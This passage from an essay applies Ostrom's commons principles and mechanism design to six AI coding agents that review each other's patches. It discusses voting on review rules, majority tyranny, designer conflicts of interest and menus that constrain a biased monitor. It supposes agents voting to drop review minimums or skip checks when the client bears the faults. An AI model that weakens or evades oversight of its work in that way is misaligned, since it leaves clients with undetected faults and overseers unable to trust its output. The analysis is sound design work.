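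Under several of these principles, the rules fit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can help change them. In the P2P Foundation's *Elinor Ostrom’s Eight Commons Governance Design Principles*, monitors are either users or accountable to users, and penalties are graduated. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, failed systems usually lack these features.

Good rules can also reduce the resources needed for monitoring. In a passage from *Governing the Commons* (1990) that Rosano quotes, Ostrom describes farmers who take turns using water. Each farmer wants to make full use of their turn, so they watch each other without devoting anything extra to monitoring. Where a community employs guards, the users watch the guards too.

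The designer of the six coding agents could copy this by giving each agent a task that builds on a colleague's patch. If that task already requires 1.50 dollars' worth of reading, a full review costs only another 0.50 dollars. The agent's share of the benefit is 0.80 dollars, so it has a reason to check the patch without being paid.

Ostrom's users suffer when their resource fails, but agents don't always bear the cost of faults. If the six agents share that cost, all of them would vote for a binding rule that each reviews one patch, because each gains 2.80 dollars. At a 1% fault rate, all of them would vote to drop the rule. The agents would therefore adapt the rule to conditions, provided they know the fault rate. But if the client bears the damage, the agents gain nothing from reviews and would vote against them even if half the patches were faulty. In that case, reviewers should answer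 to the client, who takes the place of Ostrom's users.

A majority can also choose badly when agents differ. Suppose each agent keeps its own earnings and pays for its own faults. Four agents write faults in 2% of their patches and the other two in 26%, so the average is still 10%. A rule that everyone reviews one patch would cost each careful agent 1.04 dollars and earn each careless agent 10.48 dollars. The careful agents would vote it down four to two, although the group would gain a net 16.80 dollars from it.

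Or suppose the agents go back to equal shares, and four of them vote to make the other two do all six reviews. The four gain 4.80 dollars each, and the other two lose 1.20 dollars each. Koster and colleagues recognise this danger, the "tyranny of the majority", in their own method. They suggest building protection for minorities into the planner's objective, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments.

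If the agents are copies of one model, even a unanimous vote may tell the designer little more than asking one of them would.

### Conflicts of interest on the designer's side

Human designers may also want too little checking or too much. A marketplace operator that takes a commission of 1 dollar per delivered patch and pays nothing for faults has little reason to fund reviews unless faults drive clients away. A company that sells computing time earns money from every review, so it has an incentive to encourage even reviews that cost more than they save. An operator that also owns some of the author agents could re-check its own agents less often than its competitors' agents.

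Clients can't easily correct such a designer if they see only the finished patches. Publishing the rules would help, but the operator could still apply them unevenly. A client that bears the damage could instead pick some of the reviews and re-check them, or pay someone else to do it.

### Combining rule-setters

Niranjani and colleagues propose letting a planner write the first set of rules and the agents amend it as conditions change, but they haven't tested this. Amending the rules might have helped when the multiplier fell to 0.75, but agents that can amend every rule can also vote to remove a sound rule that disadvantages them.

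Bergemann and colleagues show how a human could limit a monitor's discretion while still using what the monitor knows. The human writes a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the author might have, and the monitor must pick from it. Each schedule exactly cancels the bias it is written for. Each also lets the author choose either of two extreme settings far outside the normal range. The rewards make one of these settings attractive to the author only if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule.

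In the earlier example, if the monitor treated the author's bias as 0.2 instead of 0.3, the author would choose settings that are too high by 0.1, as the monitor prefers. But the author would jump to the upper extreme whenever the right setting was above 0.9. If that extreme is 1.6, the monitor's average loss would rise from 0.01 to about 0.03. The monitor therefore does better to pick the right schedule, and the human loses nothing. The human doesn't need to know the monitor's exact bias, only that it is no larger than 0.1 in either direction.

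Honest mistakes do more harm under the menu. A monitor that misjudged the author's bias by the same amount would also trigger the extreme setting, and the human would lose about 0.05 on average. The human must also be willing to let the author use that setting, which could be unacceptable in working software.

For the six coding agents, a designer could let a vote or a planner decide the size of the bounty, who reviews, and how many patches to review above a minimum of one in ten. The designer would still control that minimum, the record of planted errors, and the choice of reviews to re-check, because these are needed to measure whether the other rules still work.

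The agents might well vote to abolish the minimum, because at a 1% fault rate the sampled reviews cost more than they directly save. If author agents then became careless, the group would find out only from the client's complaints.
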